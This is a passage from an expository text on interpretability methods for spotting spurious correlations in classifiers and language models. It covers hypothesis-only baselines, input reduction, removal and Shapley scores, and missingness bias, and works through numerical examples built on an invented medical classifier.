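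Baselines can also combine clues that are spread over many words. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, treated a hypothesis-only model's prediction as a feature. Its z-statistic was above 420 for every label, compared with 93 for the word "sleeping". Much of that gap arises because every pair has a hypothesis-only prediction, while few pairs contain "sleeping".

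Hypothesis-only baselines remain a routine check on new data, and they have shown that when language models write the hypotheses, the label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral almost the same instructions that the SNLI crowd workers received. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. The word "swimming" appeared more than 16,000 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, 92% of the time in contradictions. With only ten words as features, a simple classifier exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the three new datasets.

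A weak baseline is harder to interpret. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that hypothesis-only models did much worse than full ones, and concludes that the hypotheses in its dataset contain no clues to the label. The drop shows that the premise helps, but ruling out such clues also requires comparing the baseline with guessing. On SNLI, the baseline falls 21 points short of the full model even though the hypotheses contain many clues.

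### Partial inputs and current language models

Researchers can run this kind of test on current language models without separate training, by leaving out part of the input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. All 12 did well above chance. GPT-5 chose the right answer 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions.

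Some of this success came from superficial clues. In one item, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the right answer.

More often, the models guessed the missing question or used facts about the options in their written reasoning. When a model tried to guess the question on ARC, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it then answered correctly, and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, and they treat the written reasoning only as soft evidence. Still, the result makes success on a partial input weaker evidence that a model relies on a spurious feature,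 because a model that can reconstruct the missing part may have a good reason to be confident.

### Removing words until the prediction changes

Feng and colleagues' word-deletion procedure, called input reduction, depends on how one measures a word's importance. If f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction y for the input x, then:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

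Feng and colleagues recalculated the importance of the remaining words after each deletion. To save computation, they estimated each word's importance from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the word's numerical representation changes. They also tried several removals in parallel to find the shortest remaining text.

On SNLI, hypotheses shrank to an average of 1.5 words. The model labelled "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977, and gave "dancing" alone the same label with a confidence of 0.706. In a task with questions about images, the questions shrank to an average of 2.3 words and confidence rose slightly.

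In one example of a reduction going wrong, a paragraph stated where two American football teams had practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. The procedure removed "Broncos" from the question first. Readers could no longer tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence hardly changed.

Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples from each task, all of which the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often people answered correctly from the original text, from the remnant, and from the remnant produced after entropy training, which fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about fragments.

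| Task | Original (%) | Remnant (%) | Remnant after entropy training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| Inference: entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| Inference: neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| Inference: contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Questions about images | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

When readers had to choose between a remnant and a randomly shortened text of the same length, they split almost evenly on most tasks. On the inference task, readers were right 47% of the time, averaged over the three labels, while guessing would give 33% whichever label they favoured. Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the remnants lack the information to support any label is therefore slightly too strong for that task.

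The question about Tesla had shrunk to "did" before the entropy training, but afterward it shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52 in the answer. Training on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect.

*On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) repeated the reduction with BERT and XLNet, which were trained on far more text than the earlier models. The average remnant on six question-answering datasets was still between one and three words long. On SQuAD, one of the six, BERT was more confident in its answer when given the remnant than when given the full question in 85% of cases.

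In SQuAD, 40% of the remnants were empty, meaning the model gave the same answer with no question at all. Its confidence in those cases came from the paragraph, so it is risky to attribute an entire prediction to a surviving word such as "did".

Longpre and colleagues also doubt that remnants are just noise. Remnants from models trained on other datasets closed 46.6% of the performance gap between randomly shortened questions and full ones. People gave exactly the right answer to 32% of BERT's remnants, compared with 17% of random ones. The entropy training made remnants easier for people to understand but lowered average performance on other datasets by 2.7 points. Some words that look meaningless to people may therefore contain information that helps the model.

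In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) ran a related experiment on eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing words from questions by part of speech. Their mildest filter removed words such as "the" and "of", and the harshest kept at most 15 nouns and numbers. Accuracy fell as more words were removed, in some cases to single digits. This doesn't contradict Feng and colleagues, who used the model's own output to choose which words to keep and checked only whether the prediction stayed the same.

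*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) supports Longpre and colleagues' view that readability is a poor guide to what a model can use. On a set of math word problems, several language models did much better with rewritten texts that people could hardly read than with texts cut down to their most influential words, even though the shortened texts were easier for people to follow.

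### Can a one-word input show how a model reads a sentence?

One objection to Gardner and colleagues' test is that a lone word beside an empty field is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may reflect how the model handles strange inputs and have little to do with how it uses the word in a sentence. They accept that the test may not fully reflect how models treat words in context, but they chose it because swapping high-z words for low-z words in real sentences would make most of those sentences nonsensical. They consider the one-word output a reasonable estimate of the model's prior leaning for that word.

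Gardner and colleagues also cite evidence from complete sentences. They examined a subset of SNLI that other researchers had selected because its examples were ambiguous to a model during training. Models trained on this subset generalised better, and it contained far fewer words with a high z than a random sample of the same size.

Wu and colleagues tested the connection more directly by removing training pairs that contributed to high z-statistics. A BERT model trained on all of SNLI scored 90.5% on the ordinary test and 80.3% on a harder one without the pairs that a hypothesis-only model can solve. When trained on the remaining pairs, less than a quarter of the original set, it scored 84.9% and 80.5% on the same tests. The gap between the tests shrank from 10.1 to 4.4 points, which suggests that the original model had used these clues in ordinary sentences. The filter also covered features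 such as sentence length and word overlap, so the smaller gap is not due to single words alone.

Feng and colleagues treat the strangeness of the inputs as part of the finding, because a model should be uncertain about text that makes no sense. That is a fair criticism of the model's confidence, but it doesn't establish that the surviving word drove the original prediction. Overconfidence may also not fully explain why the remnants are so short. BERT and XLNet belong to a type of model that earlier studies had found to be better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, yet Longpre and colleagues found that these models' remnants were about as short.

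Researchers deliberately give meaningless inputs to language models that answer from a prompt. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that replaces the text with "N/A" or removes it, on the assumption that the label probabilities should then be uniform. The method treats any departure from uniform as the model's bias towards certain labels and corrects for it.

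*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) expresses several such corrections for two-label tasks as one rule that predicts the positive label if its log odds exceed a reference value. This value can come from a meaningless input, random words typical of the task, or the average over a batch of real inputs. Any of these could also supply the reference prediction for scoring a single word.

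## Scoring a feature by what the prediction loses without it

A removal score measures how much the prediction changes when one feature is withheld from the complete input. If the model gives a patient's X-ray the same probability of pneumonia with or without the hospital tag, the tag does not seem to be responsible for that probability.

The main argument for removal scores is that they concern the prediction the patient received. A stand-alone score describes the model's output for an almost empty input, while a removal score leaves the lungs, ribs and everything else in place. A removal score can therefore detect a feature that matters only in combination with others, such as the tag in the classifier that outputs 0.9 when exactly one of its two inputs is present. The base rate also cancels out. The irrelevant record number scored 0.531 bits on its own, but its removal score is zero because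 a sensible model makes the same prediction with or without it.

### Four measures of one change

In the first invented classifier, a lesion with an irregular shape and a hospital tag gets a 0.9 probability of disease. To remove the tag, we keep the irregular shape and average the output over images with and without a tag, which gives (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75. If p is the prediction from the full input and q is the prediction without the feature, we can measure the change in at least four ways:

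Probability drop: 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15

Loss of divergence from uniform: D(p‖U) − D(q‖U) = 0.531 − 0.189 = 0.342 bits

Weight of evidence: log₂(0.9/0.1) − log₂(0.75/0.25) = 1.585 bits

Kullback-Leibler divergence: D(p‖q) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.105 bits

The weight of evidence has the same form as before, except that the shape is now known. The tag had a weight of 0.893 bits when it was the only feature. Its weight is larger here because it still adds 0.15 to the probability, and the same increase multiplies the odds by more when the probability is already high.

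The table compares the tag with the shape and with three other changes that a removal could cause.

| Output with the feature, then without it | Probability drop | Loss of divergence from uniform (bits) | Weight of evidence (bits) | Kullback-Leibler divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.75 (tag) | 0.15 | 0.342 | 1.585 | 0.105 |
| 0.9, 0.65 (shape) | 0.25 | 0.465 | 2.277 | 0.242 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | 6.340 | 2.536 |
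| 0.9, 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.183 | −1.078 | 0.030 |
| 0.999, 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.069 | 3.335 | 0.010 |

All four measures rank the shape above the tag, but they disagree about the other rows. When the output goes from 0.9 to 0.1, the model reverses its diagnosis with the same confidence, so the loss of divergence is zero. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) rejects differences in entropy for this reason. A model that answers questions about images may be wrong without the image and right with it but confident both times, so the two entropies would be almost the same.

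In the fourth row, the feature was evidence against the disease, so removing it raises the output, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence is still positive. *Not All Tokens See Equally* presents this as an advantage because it uses the score to guide training, where zero should mean that the image had no effect. A doctor who wants to know whether the tag raised or lowered the probability would need one of the other measures.

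The last row has the smallest probability drop but a larger weight of evidence than either the tag or the shape, because the odds rise from 99 to 999. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 rarely matters for one patient, but in a screening programme with a well-calibrated model, it means one false alarm in a thousand such cases instead of one in a hundred.

With three or more classes, removing a feature can also move probability between the less likely classes. If the prediction changes from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the first three measures are zero for the most likely class, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.317 bits. *To See or To Please* (2026) prefers the divergence to a probability difference because the divergence accounts for the whole distribution.

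### Prediction difference analysis

In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed removal scores as a general way to explain single predictions. Their method, prediction difference analysis, compares the probability of a class given the full input with its probability when one feature is unknown. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, describe the three ways the original method offered to make a feature unknown. One can label it as unknown, which few classifiers allow, or retrain the classifier without it, which is impractical for a large neural network. The third option is to average over the values the feature could have had:

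p(c | x without i) = Σ p(v | x without i) × p(c | x with feature i set to v)

Here c is the class, x is the input and the sum runs over all values v of feature i. The first factor, the probability of v given the other features, is hard to estimate when there are many features. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko replaced it with the overall frequency of v in the data, which is how the tag's 0.75 was calculated.

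They scored the change by the weight of evidence. Because the odds are infinite when a probability is 1, they first replaced each probability p with (pN + 1) / (N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. With two classes, a certain prediction then has odds of N + 1, so its log odds are about 10 bits for a thousand training examples and 20 bits for a million. Scores for near-certain predictions therefore depend partly on the size of the training set.

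Zintgraf and colleagues adapted the method to image networks. Removing a single pixel takes away little information, since its neighbours nearly determine its value, so they removed patches of 10 by 10 pixels and filled each one with values that were likely given the surrounding pixels. They moved the patch across the image and gave each pixel the average score of the patches that contained it. With this fill-in, a region scores highly only if it matters for the class and can't be predicted from the surrounding pixels. Analysing one image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

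The resulting maps differed between networks. For a photograph of a balloon, AlexNet, an older network, seemed to depend more on the sky, while VGG depended heavily on the basket. For a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face raised the probability of the correct class, but parts of its body lowered it. Zintgraf and colleagues think the network probably treated the body as evidence for its second choice, a white wolf. Class probabilities add up to 1, so a feature can lower the probability of one class by supporting another.

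They could separate the two effects by also scoring the network's values before it converts them to probabilities. For a photograph of an elephant, the three most likely classes were all kinds of elephant, and their maps looked similar before the conversion. The maps made after the conversion showed that the network used the ears to distinguish between the three.

### Why covering a feature differs from deleting it

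Many removal scores use a simpler fill-in, such as a grey square or a blank word, and the model may react to the fill-in itself. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from film reviews. A classifier was 0.979 confident that "It's also, clearly, great fun." was positive. Replacing the second comma with the blank that pads short texts lowered its confidence to 0.890. By weight of evidence, this comma scores about 2.5 bits, far more than the hospital tag.

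Kim and colleagues instead averaged the output over words to which a language model assigned high probability in that position. Words that human annotators had labelled neutral scored 0.175 on average with blanks and 0.053 with likely words. Since neutral words should contribute little, this is good evidence that blanks exaggerate their importance.

The effect can be stronger in images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded how the predictions of a convolutional network, ResNet-50, changed. The network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because scattered black squares make a photograph resemble these objects. Once a quarter of an image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with what remained visible, a distortion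 the researchers call missingness bias.

The bias can make removal scores almost meaningless. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that blanks out many combinations of regions and estimates each region's importance from the results. When they ran it with eight fill-in colours, the regions it ranked highest for the ResNet agreed across colours barely more than random choices would. Blacking out the top-ranked regions also changed the ResNet's predictions no faster than blacking out random ones.

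Vision transformers don't need a fill-in when part of an image is removed. A convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so every position needs a value. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its layers can combine any number of tokens, so one can delete a token and run the model on the rest. This avoids adding a uniform area with sharp edges to the image, as a grey square would.

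When Jain and colleagues deleted tokens, the transformer usually kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image. When the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Deletion isn't perfectly neutral, since a model trained only on complete images has never received an incomplete set of tokens, but these results suggest this mismatch has only a small effect.

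Retraining convolutional networks with randomly blacked-out patches greatly reduced the bias, but the retrained network is not the one whose predictions needed explaining. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output probabilities.

### Deleting image patches one at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used token deletion to look for spurious features. Their models divide each image into 196 patches. For every image, they deleted one patch, recorded the model's output, put the patch back and went on to the next. The influence of patch k is a probability drop:

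Δₖ = p(correct class | all patches) − p(correct class | all patches except k)

They then checked whether the influential patches lay inside the bounding box, a rectangle that human annotators had drawn around the object. They summarised the result in two numbers, the average and the maximum Token Spuriosity Index:

A-TSI = average influence outside the box / average influence inside the box

M-TSI = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside the box

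Kang and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a sign of spurious correlations. Suppose the average influence is 0.004 inside the box and 0.002 outside it, so the A-TSI is 0.5. If the most influential patch inside the box has an influence of 0.03 and a watermarked patch outside it has 0.06, the M-TSI is 2. The maximum detects a single strong watermark that the average would hide.

The main experiment used about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, excluding 11,221 whose boxes covered more than 160 of the 196 patches. Kang and colleagues compared three models with the same architecture but different training. The supervised model learned from labelled images, while the DINO and MAE models first learned from unlabelled images. The table gives the average indices for the 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly and the 12,458 that at least one got wrong.

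| Model | M-TSI, all correct | M-TSI, at least one wrong | A-TSI, all correct | A-TSI, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Patches inside the box usually mattered more than those outside it. DINO had the lowest scores throughout, so the training method seems to affect how much a model relies on the surroundings. Kang and colleagues also conclude that correctly classified images contain fewer spurious features. The M-TSI supports this, but the A-TSI shows the opposite for the supervised model and MAE. The influence formula is based on the probability of the correct class, so it doesn't show which patches led a model to a wrong answer.

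The M-TSI was especially high for small objects. In the images that at least one model got wrong, the supervised model's M-TSI averaged 1.63 when the box covered at most 40 patches and 0.39 when it covered more than 120. Kang and colleagues infer that the M-TSI is better than the A-TSI at detecting spurious correlations for small objects. However, part of the pattern arises because a smaller box leaves more patches outside it. If influence were spread randomly over the image, the most influential patch would fall outside a 40-patch box about 80% of the time, compared with 18% for a 160-patch box.

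Among correctly classified images, space bar, puck and ping-pong ball were the three classes with the highest average M-TSI in every model. To find out why some images scored so high, Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred of them. Some models had relied on watermarks, and in sports photographs they often relied on the people. Other high scores came from the annotations or the classes. In the rapeseed class, for instance, one box covered a few plants and another covered the whole field. Images labelled "space bar" looked almost identical to those labelled "typewriter keyboard".

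These cases show that a bounding box can be a poor marker of the core feature. A model that recognises a space bar by the keys around it gets a high score, but those keys are hardly a spurious clue. Conversely, a watermark printed across the object counts as core because it lies inside the box. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the index measures reliance on anything outside the annotated region, which is only a proxy for spurious features. When they replaced the boxes with outlines of the objects, most scores changed by less than 0.05. Outlines exclude the background in the corners of the box, but they don't show whether the other keys are part of what makes a space bar recognisable.

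Kang and colleagues had no labels showing which features were truly spurious, so they compared their indices with a second test, which added noise either to the core regions or to everything else. On 4,375 images, the two tests agreed 59.5% to 79.5% of the time on whether the score was above 1, depending on the model and index. Two tests that both score most images below 1 would often agree by chance, so the lower figures are weak support for the indices.

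In the last experiment, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the three models to classify invasive breast masses in mammograms, and treated the breast as the core region. In their high-scoring examples, the models gave weight to areas outside the breast, such as fat tissue in the chest. The examples show what the method can find, but not how often the models rely on such areas or whether this causes wrong diagnoses. Because the whole breast counts as core, the score would also miss reliance on irrelevant tissue next to the mass.

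### Averages over a dataset

Permutation importance estimates the effect of removing a feature across a whole dataset. It shuffles the feature's values among the test examples, so that each patient receives another patient's value, and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. The feature keeps its usual range of values but loses its connection to the label. Shuffling can also create combinations of feature values that never occur in reality.

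A feature can affect a model's confidence without affecting its accuracy. Suppose the invented classifier is perfectly calibrated and diagnoses disease whenever its output is above 0.5. It then diagnoses disease in every irregular lesion and no others, and is right 75% of the time. Shuffling the tag changes none of these diagnoses, so the tag's permutation importance is zero, while shuffling the shape lowers accuracy to 50%. Yet the tag shifts every patient's predicted probability of disease by 0.3. The average logarithmic loss penalises a model for giving the true outcome a low probability, and shuffling the tag increases this loss by 0.194 bits.

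Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, used shuffling to measure how much a model relies on an entire modality, such as the image or the text:

perceptual score = accuracy on the full input − accuracy with that modality shuffled

LXMERT, a model that answers questions about photographs, was right 69.0% of the time on the VQAv2 dataset. Its accuracy fell to 36.5% when each question came with a random image, and to 27.4% when each image came with a random question. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 31.4% of the time. LXMERT therefore relied on both the image and the question, and somewhat more on the question.

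Gat and colleagues compare models by dividing the score either by the largest possible gain over the most common answer or by the model's own accuracy. The choice can change the ranking. LXMERT's image score was 32.5 points, while LMH, a less accurate model, scored 26.4. As a share of each model's own accuracy, LMH's score was higher, at 48.6% compared with 47.2% for LXMERT.

A low score can lead to a useful diagnosis. CSS was the most accurate model Gat and colleagues tested on VQA-CP, a dataset designed to stop models from doing well by giving common answers. But shuffling the images lowered its accuracy on yes/no questions only from 83.1% to 82.5%. They noticed that the usual answer to some kinds of question differed between the training and test data, and that the artificial examples CSS adds to its training data evened out the "yes" and "no" answers. They then trained LMH on the samples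 from CSS without modifying the images or questions. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost the same as CSS's 57.9%, which is strong evidence that the improvement came from balancing the answers.

### Measuring reliance on images in current models

Accuracy is too coarse a measure for models that write long answers, because the image may affect only a few words. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measures the image's effect on each word or word fragment separately, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's output with the real image and its output with a masked one. When a model solved maths problems with diagrams, the image made little difference to most words and mattered most for a few, mainly numbers, geometric concepts and logical operators. An average over the whole answer would therefore mostly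 reflect words that hardly depend on the image.

*To See or To Please* averages the divergence over the 30% of positions where it is highest. The paper notes that a model that honestly refuses to answer without the image gets a high score, because its output changes from a factual answer to a refusal. So a high score shows that the image changed the output, but not that the model interpreted the image correctly.

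The same score can reveal changes that accuracy misses. In *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and tested them on the earlier ones. Training a model to reproduce its previous answers reduced the average loss of accuracy from 2.72% to 1.57%. But it also raised the share of comparisons in which accuracy hardly fell while the model came to rely on different evidence, from 14.4% under ordinary training to 66.3%. Some of that increase follows from the definition, since a comparison counts only if accuracy hardly fell.

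Gat and colleagues found that models usually relied more on the question than on the image, and that newer, more accurate models tended to rely less on the image than older ones. Results from 2026 are more varied. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh and Gupta (2026) gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, then gradually made one harder to read. On arithmetic problems, five of six models shifted more strongly away from degraded text than from degraded images. When a chart contradicted a written report, all six shifted more strongly away from a degraded chart than from a degraded report, as did GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

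A removal score averaged over a dataset depends on the test questions as well as the model. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) controls how its questions are phrased, and the accuracy of open models fell sharply when it withheld the images.

### When either feature is enough

Suppose a third version of the classifier outputs 0.9 if the lesion is irregular, the tag is present, or both, and 0.1 otherwise. For a patient with both features, removing the tag leaves the output at 0.9 because the irregular shape is enough to produce it, so all four measures are zero. Removing only the shape has no effect either. Yet the tag alone produces 0.9 whatever the shape, so its stand-alone score is 0.531 bits. Removing both features lowers the output to 0.7, the average over the four equally common combinations.

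Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, make the same point with the expression "1 or 1". Someone evaluating it will answer 1 even if one of the values is hidden. Judged by removal, neither value matters, which can't be right. They criticized several methods on these grounds, including prediction difference analysis, although Kononenko had helped develop it. The software package *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models* includes this method and describes it as fast, but warns that it might miss what a model expresses redundantly.

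This kind of redundancy is common in real data. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, masking the single most influential patch lowered the supervised model's confidence by an average of 0.06, and masking the top 20 lowered it by 0.20. A watermark that spans several patches could therefore strongly influence a prediction even if no single patch scores highly. Gat and colleagues found that shuffling the image captions had almost no effect on models that converse about a picture. They suggest that the captions were redundant, but a model that ignored the captions would get the same score.

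The blind spot matters most when a model moves to a new setting. The third classifier also predicts 0.9 for a patient with a tag and a regular lesion, and removing the tag lowers this to 0.5. An audit that includes such patients would detect the reliance on the tag. If nearly all the tagged patients in the test data have irregular lesions, the audit would probably miss it, and the model would then give false alarms for patients with regular lesions at a hospital that tags everyone.

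Removing features two at a time would work for this example, but an image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and the test would still miss a clue that appears in three places. Štrumbelj and Kononenko solve this by measuring the change over every possible subset of the features.

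## Sharing the prediction among all the features

A Shapley share is a feature's contribution to a prediction, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed to the model. Lloyd Shapley devised the calculation in the early 1950s to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. For a classifier, the features are the members, and the prediction, or some score of it, is their joint earnings.

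Stand-alone and removal scores cover only two extremes, which is the reason for sharing the prediction among all the features. A stand-alone score measures what a feature adds when no other feature is known, and a removal score measures what it adds when all the others are known. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that a measure should also consider every set of known features in between, because removal scores underrate redundant features and stand-alone scores underrate complementary ones.

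In the invented classifier, either an irregular shape or a hospital tag is enough to raise the prediction from the average of 0.7 to 0.9. When a patient has both features, removing either one changes nothing, so both have removal scores of zero. But whichever feature is added first contributes 0.2 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.1.

In the classifier that outputs 0.9 only when exactly one of the two features, an irregular lesion or a tag, is present, both stand-alone scores are zero. For an irregular lesion without a tag, adding the first fact, either the shape or the absence of the tag, leaves the prediction at 0.5, and adding the second raises it to 0.9. Each fact comes second in half of the orderings, so each gets half of the 0.4 increase, or 0.2.

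### The formula and its axioms

Let u(S) be the value of revealing only the features in the set S, for instance the model's average output when it knows those features. With d features in total, the share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [u(S and i) − u(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the proportion of the d! possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which it comes second, and 1/3 when it comes last.

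With d features, the stand-alone and removal scores each have a weight of 1/d in the average. With two features, they make up the whole average. For an image with 196 patches, each has a weight of about half a percent, and the remaining weight goes to scores from partly revealed images.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the difference between the value of all the features and the value of none (efficiency). Two features that always contribute the same amount must get equal shares (symmetry). A feature that never changes the value must get zero (dummy). If the value is the sum of two other values, each feature's share must be the sum of its shares of those two (additivity). For a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each feature's share is therefore the sum of its shares for the individual trees.

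In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues note that stand-alone and removal scores already satisfy the last three conditions. Unlike those scores, the Shapley share also satisfies efficiency. The Banzhaf value, an alternative that gives every set S the same weight, does not. Efficiency may not matter to someone who only wants to rank features, since a ranking doesn't require the scores to add up to a particular total.

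### Sharing bits and sharing probability

The original invented classifier predicts a 0.9 probability of disease for the patient, who has an irregular lesion and a tag. Suppose we share the prediction's divergence from the uniform distribution, which is 0.531 bits, among the features.

| Order | Tag adds (bits) | Shape adds (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, then shape | 0.066 | 0.465 | 0.531 |
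| Shape, then tag | 0.342 | 0.189 | 0.531 |
| Average | 0.204 | 0.327 | 0.531 |

The tag's share is (0.066 + 0.342) / 2 = 0.204 bits. The two stand-alone scores add up to 0.255 bits, and the two removal scores add up to 0.807 bits.

If we divide the probability itself between the features, the tag adds 0.15 and the shape adds 0.25, whichever we add first. These shares sum to 0.4, the difference between the prediction of 0.9 and the average output of 0.5. The order matters only when we measure in bits, because the same step in probability adds more bits when the prediction is already far from 0.5.

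The two kinds of share can also have opposite signs. A patient with a tag and a regular lesion has a predicted probability of disease of 0.4. The tag still raises this probability by 0.15, but its share of the divergence from uniform is −0.047 bits, because it moves the prediction closer to an even split and so makes the model less certain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the shares for a model's probability, its log odds and its final yes/no decision could also differ in sign and in which feature ranked as most important.

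Shares can also describe a whole dataset. Covert and colleagues propose SAGE, a method that divides the reduction in a model's average loss among the features. If the model outputs the true probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, the total is the mutual information between the features and the label. Under these conditions, the tag in the invented classifier gets 0.079 bits and the shape 0.201. The tag therefore accounts for 28% of the information across all patients, although its permutation importance, based on accuracy, was zero. For the patient with both features, the tag accounts for 38% of the divergence.

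### Information-theoretic Shapley values

Watson and colleagues compare several value functions from information theory. The simplest, the negative entropy of the prediction, gives the same shares as the divergence from uniform, because the two differ only by the constant log K, which cancels when one value is subtracted from another. The shares sum to the total reduction in entropy.

The second value function, which comes from an earlier method called SHAP-KL, measures how close the prediction from S is to the full prediction:

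u(S) = −D(p‖p_S)

Here p is the prediction from all the features and p_S is the prediction from those in S. When every feature is revealed, p_S equals p and the value is zero. When none are revealed, p_S is the label's overall distribution, such as 34.2% pneumonia at Mount Sinai. By the efficiency axiom, the shares sum to the divergence of p from that overall distribution. This total equals the divergence of p from the uniform distribution only when the classes are equally common.

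In the example, revealing the tag first reduces the remaining divergence by 0.289 bits, from 0.531 to 0.242, and revealing it second reduces it by 0.105 bits, to zero. The tag's share is the average of these two reductions, 0.197 bits, and the shape's share is 0.334 bits. When the classes are unbalanced, the totals in the divergence and entropy games differ too. For the patient whose test result lowered the prediction from a base rate of 0.9 to 0.5, the total is 0.737 bits in the divergence game and −0.531 bits in the entropy game.

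In their experiments, Watson and colleagues use a third value function, which is easier to compute because it needs only the model's complete predictions. They fill in the missing features many times and average the entropies of the resulting predictions. The table shows the share each feature gets in each game for the invented classifier. Entropy reductions are positive when a feature makes the model more certain.

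| What is shared | Tag, prediction 0.9 | Shape, prediction 0.9 | Tag, prediction 0.4 | Shape, prediction 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Divergence from uniform (bits) | 0.204 | 0.327 | −0.047 | 0.076 |
| Divergence game (bits) | 0.197 | 0.334 | −0.040 | 0.069 |
| Reduction in average entropy (bits) | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

The last game gives the tag and the shape equal credit. The classifier's four complete predictions have an average entropy of 0.720 bits, and knowing only one feature never changes that average. The entropy falls to 0.469 bits only when both features are known, so each gets half of the reduction. This split reasonably explains why the model is more certain about this patient than about most, but it doesn't explain what drove the probability to 0.9.

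The experiments mostly test whether the shares reveal effects that the researchers planted. In a simulation with ten features, five determined the average outcome and the other five determined how widely outcomes varied. For each of these two quantities, the shares of the five features that did not affect it clustered around zero. When the researchers deleted half of the training values, the shares still ranked important features above unimportant ones better than chance, with an AUC of 0.682.

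Watson and colleagues added a little noise to one feature of the test data in four standard datasets, including ones on breast cancer and diabetes, and their method gave that feature large positive or negative shares. They also applied the method to film reviews. One review said a film was "not Great Cinema" but entertaining, and the method traced the model's uncertainty to that sentence. The noise test is the stronger evidence, because nobody knows for certain which words should make a model unsure.

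### Predictions with several outputs

Some models predict several outputs together, such as electricity demand in each hour of a day. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends the average-entropy game to these models. Explaining each output separately can miss a feature that affects only how the outputs are linked.

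For example, suppose a model gives every patient a 50% chance of being ill this week and a 50% chance next week. Patients with a chronic condition are ill in both weeks or in neither, while for everyone else the two weeks are independent. The prediction for each week has an entropy of 1 bit for every patient, so the condition's share is zero in both weeks. But the joint entropy of the two weeks is 1 bit for patients with the condition and 2 bits for those without it. If half of the patients have the condition and it is the only feature, its share of the joint entropy is −0.5 bits for those who have it.

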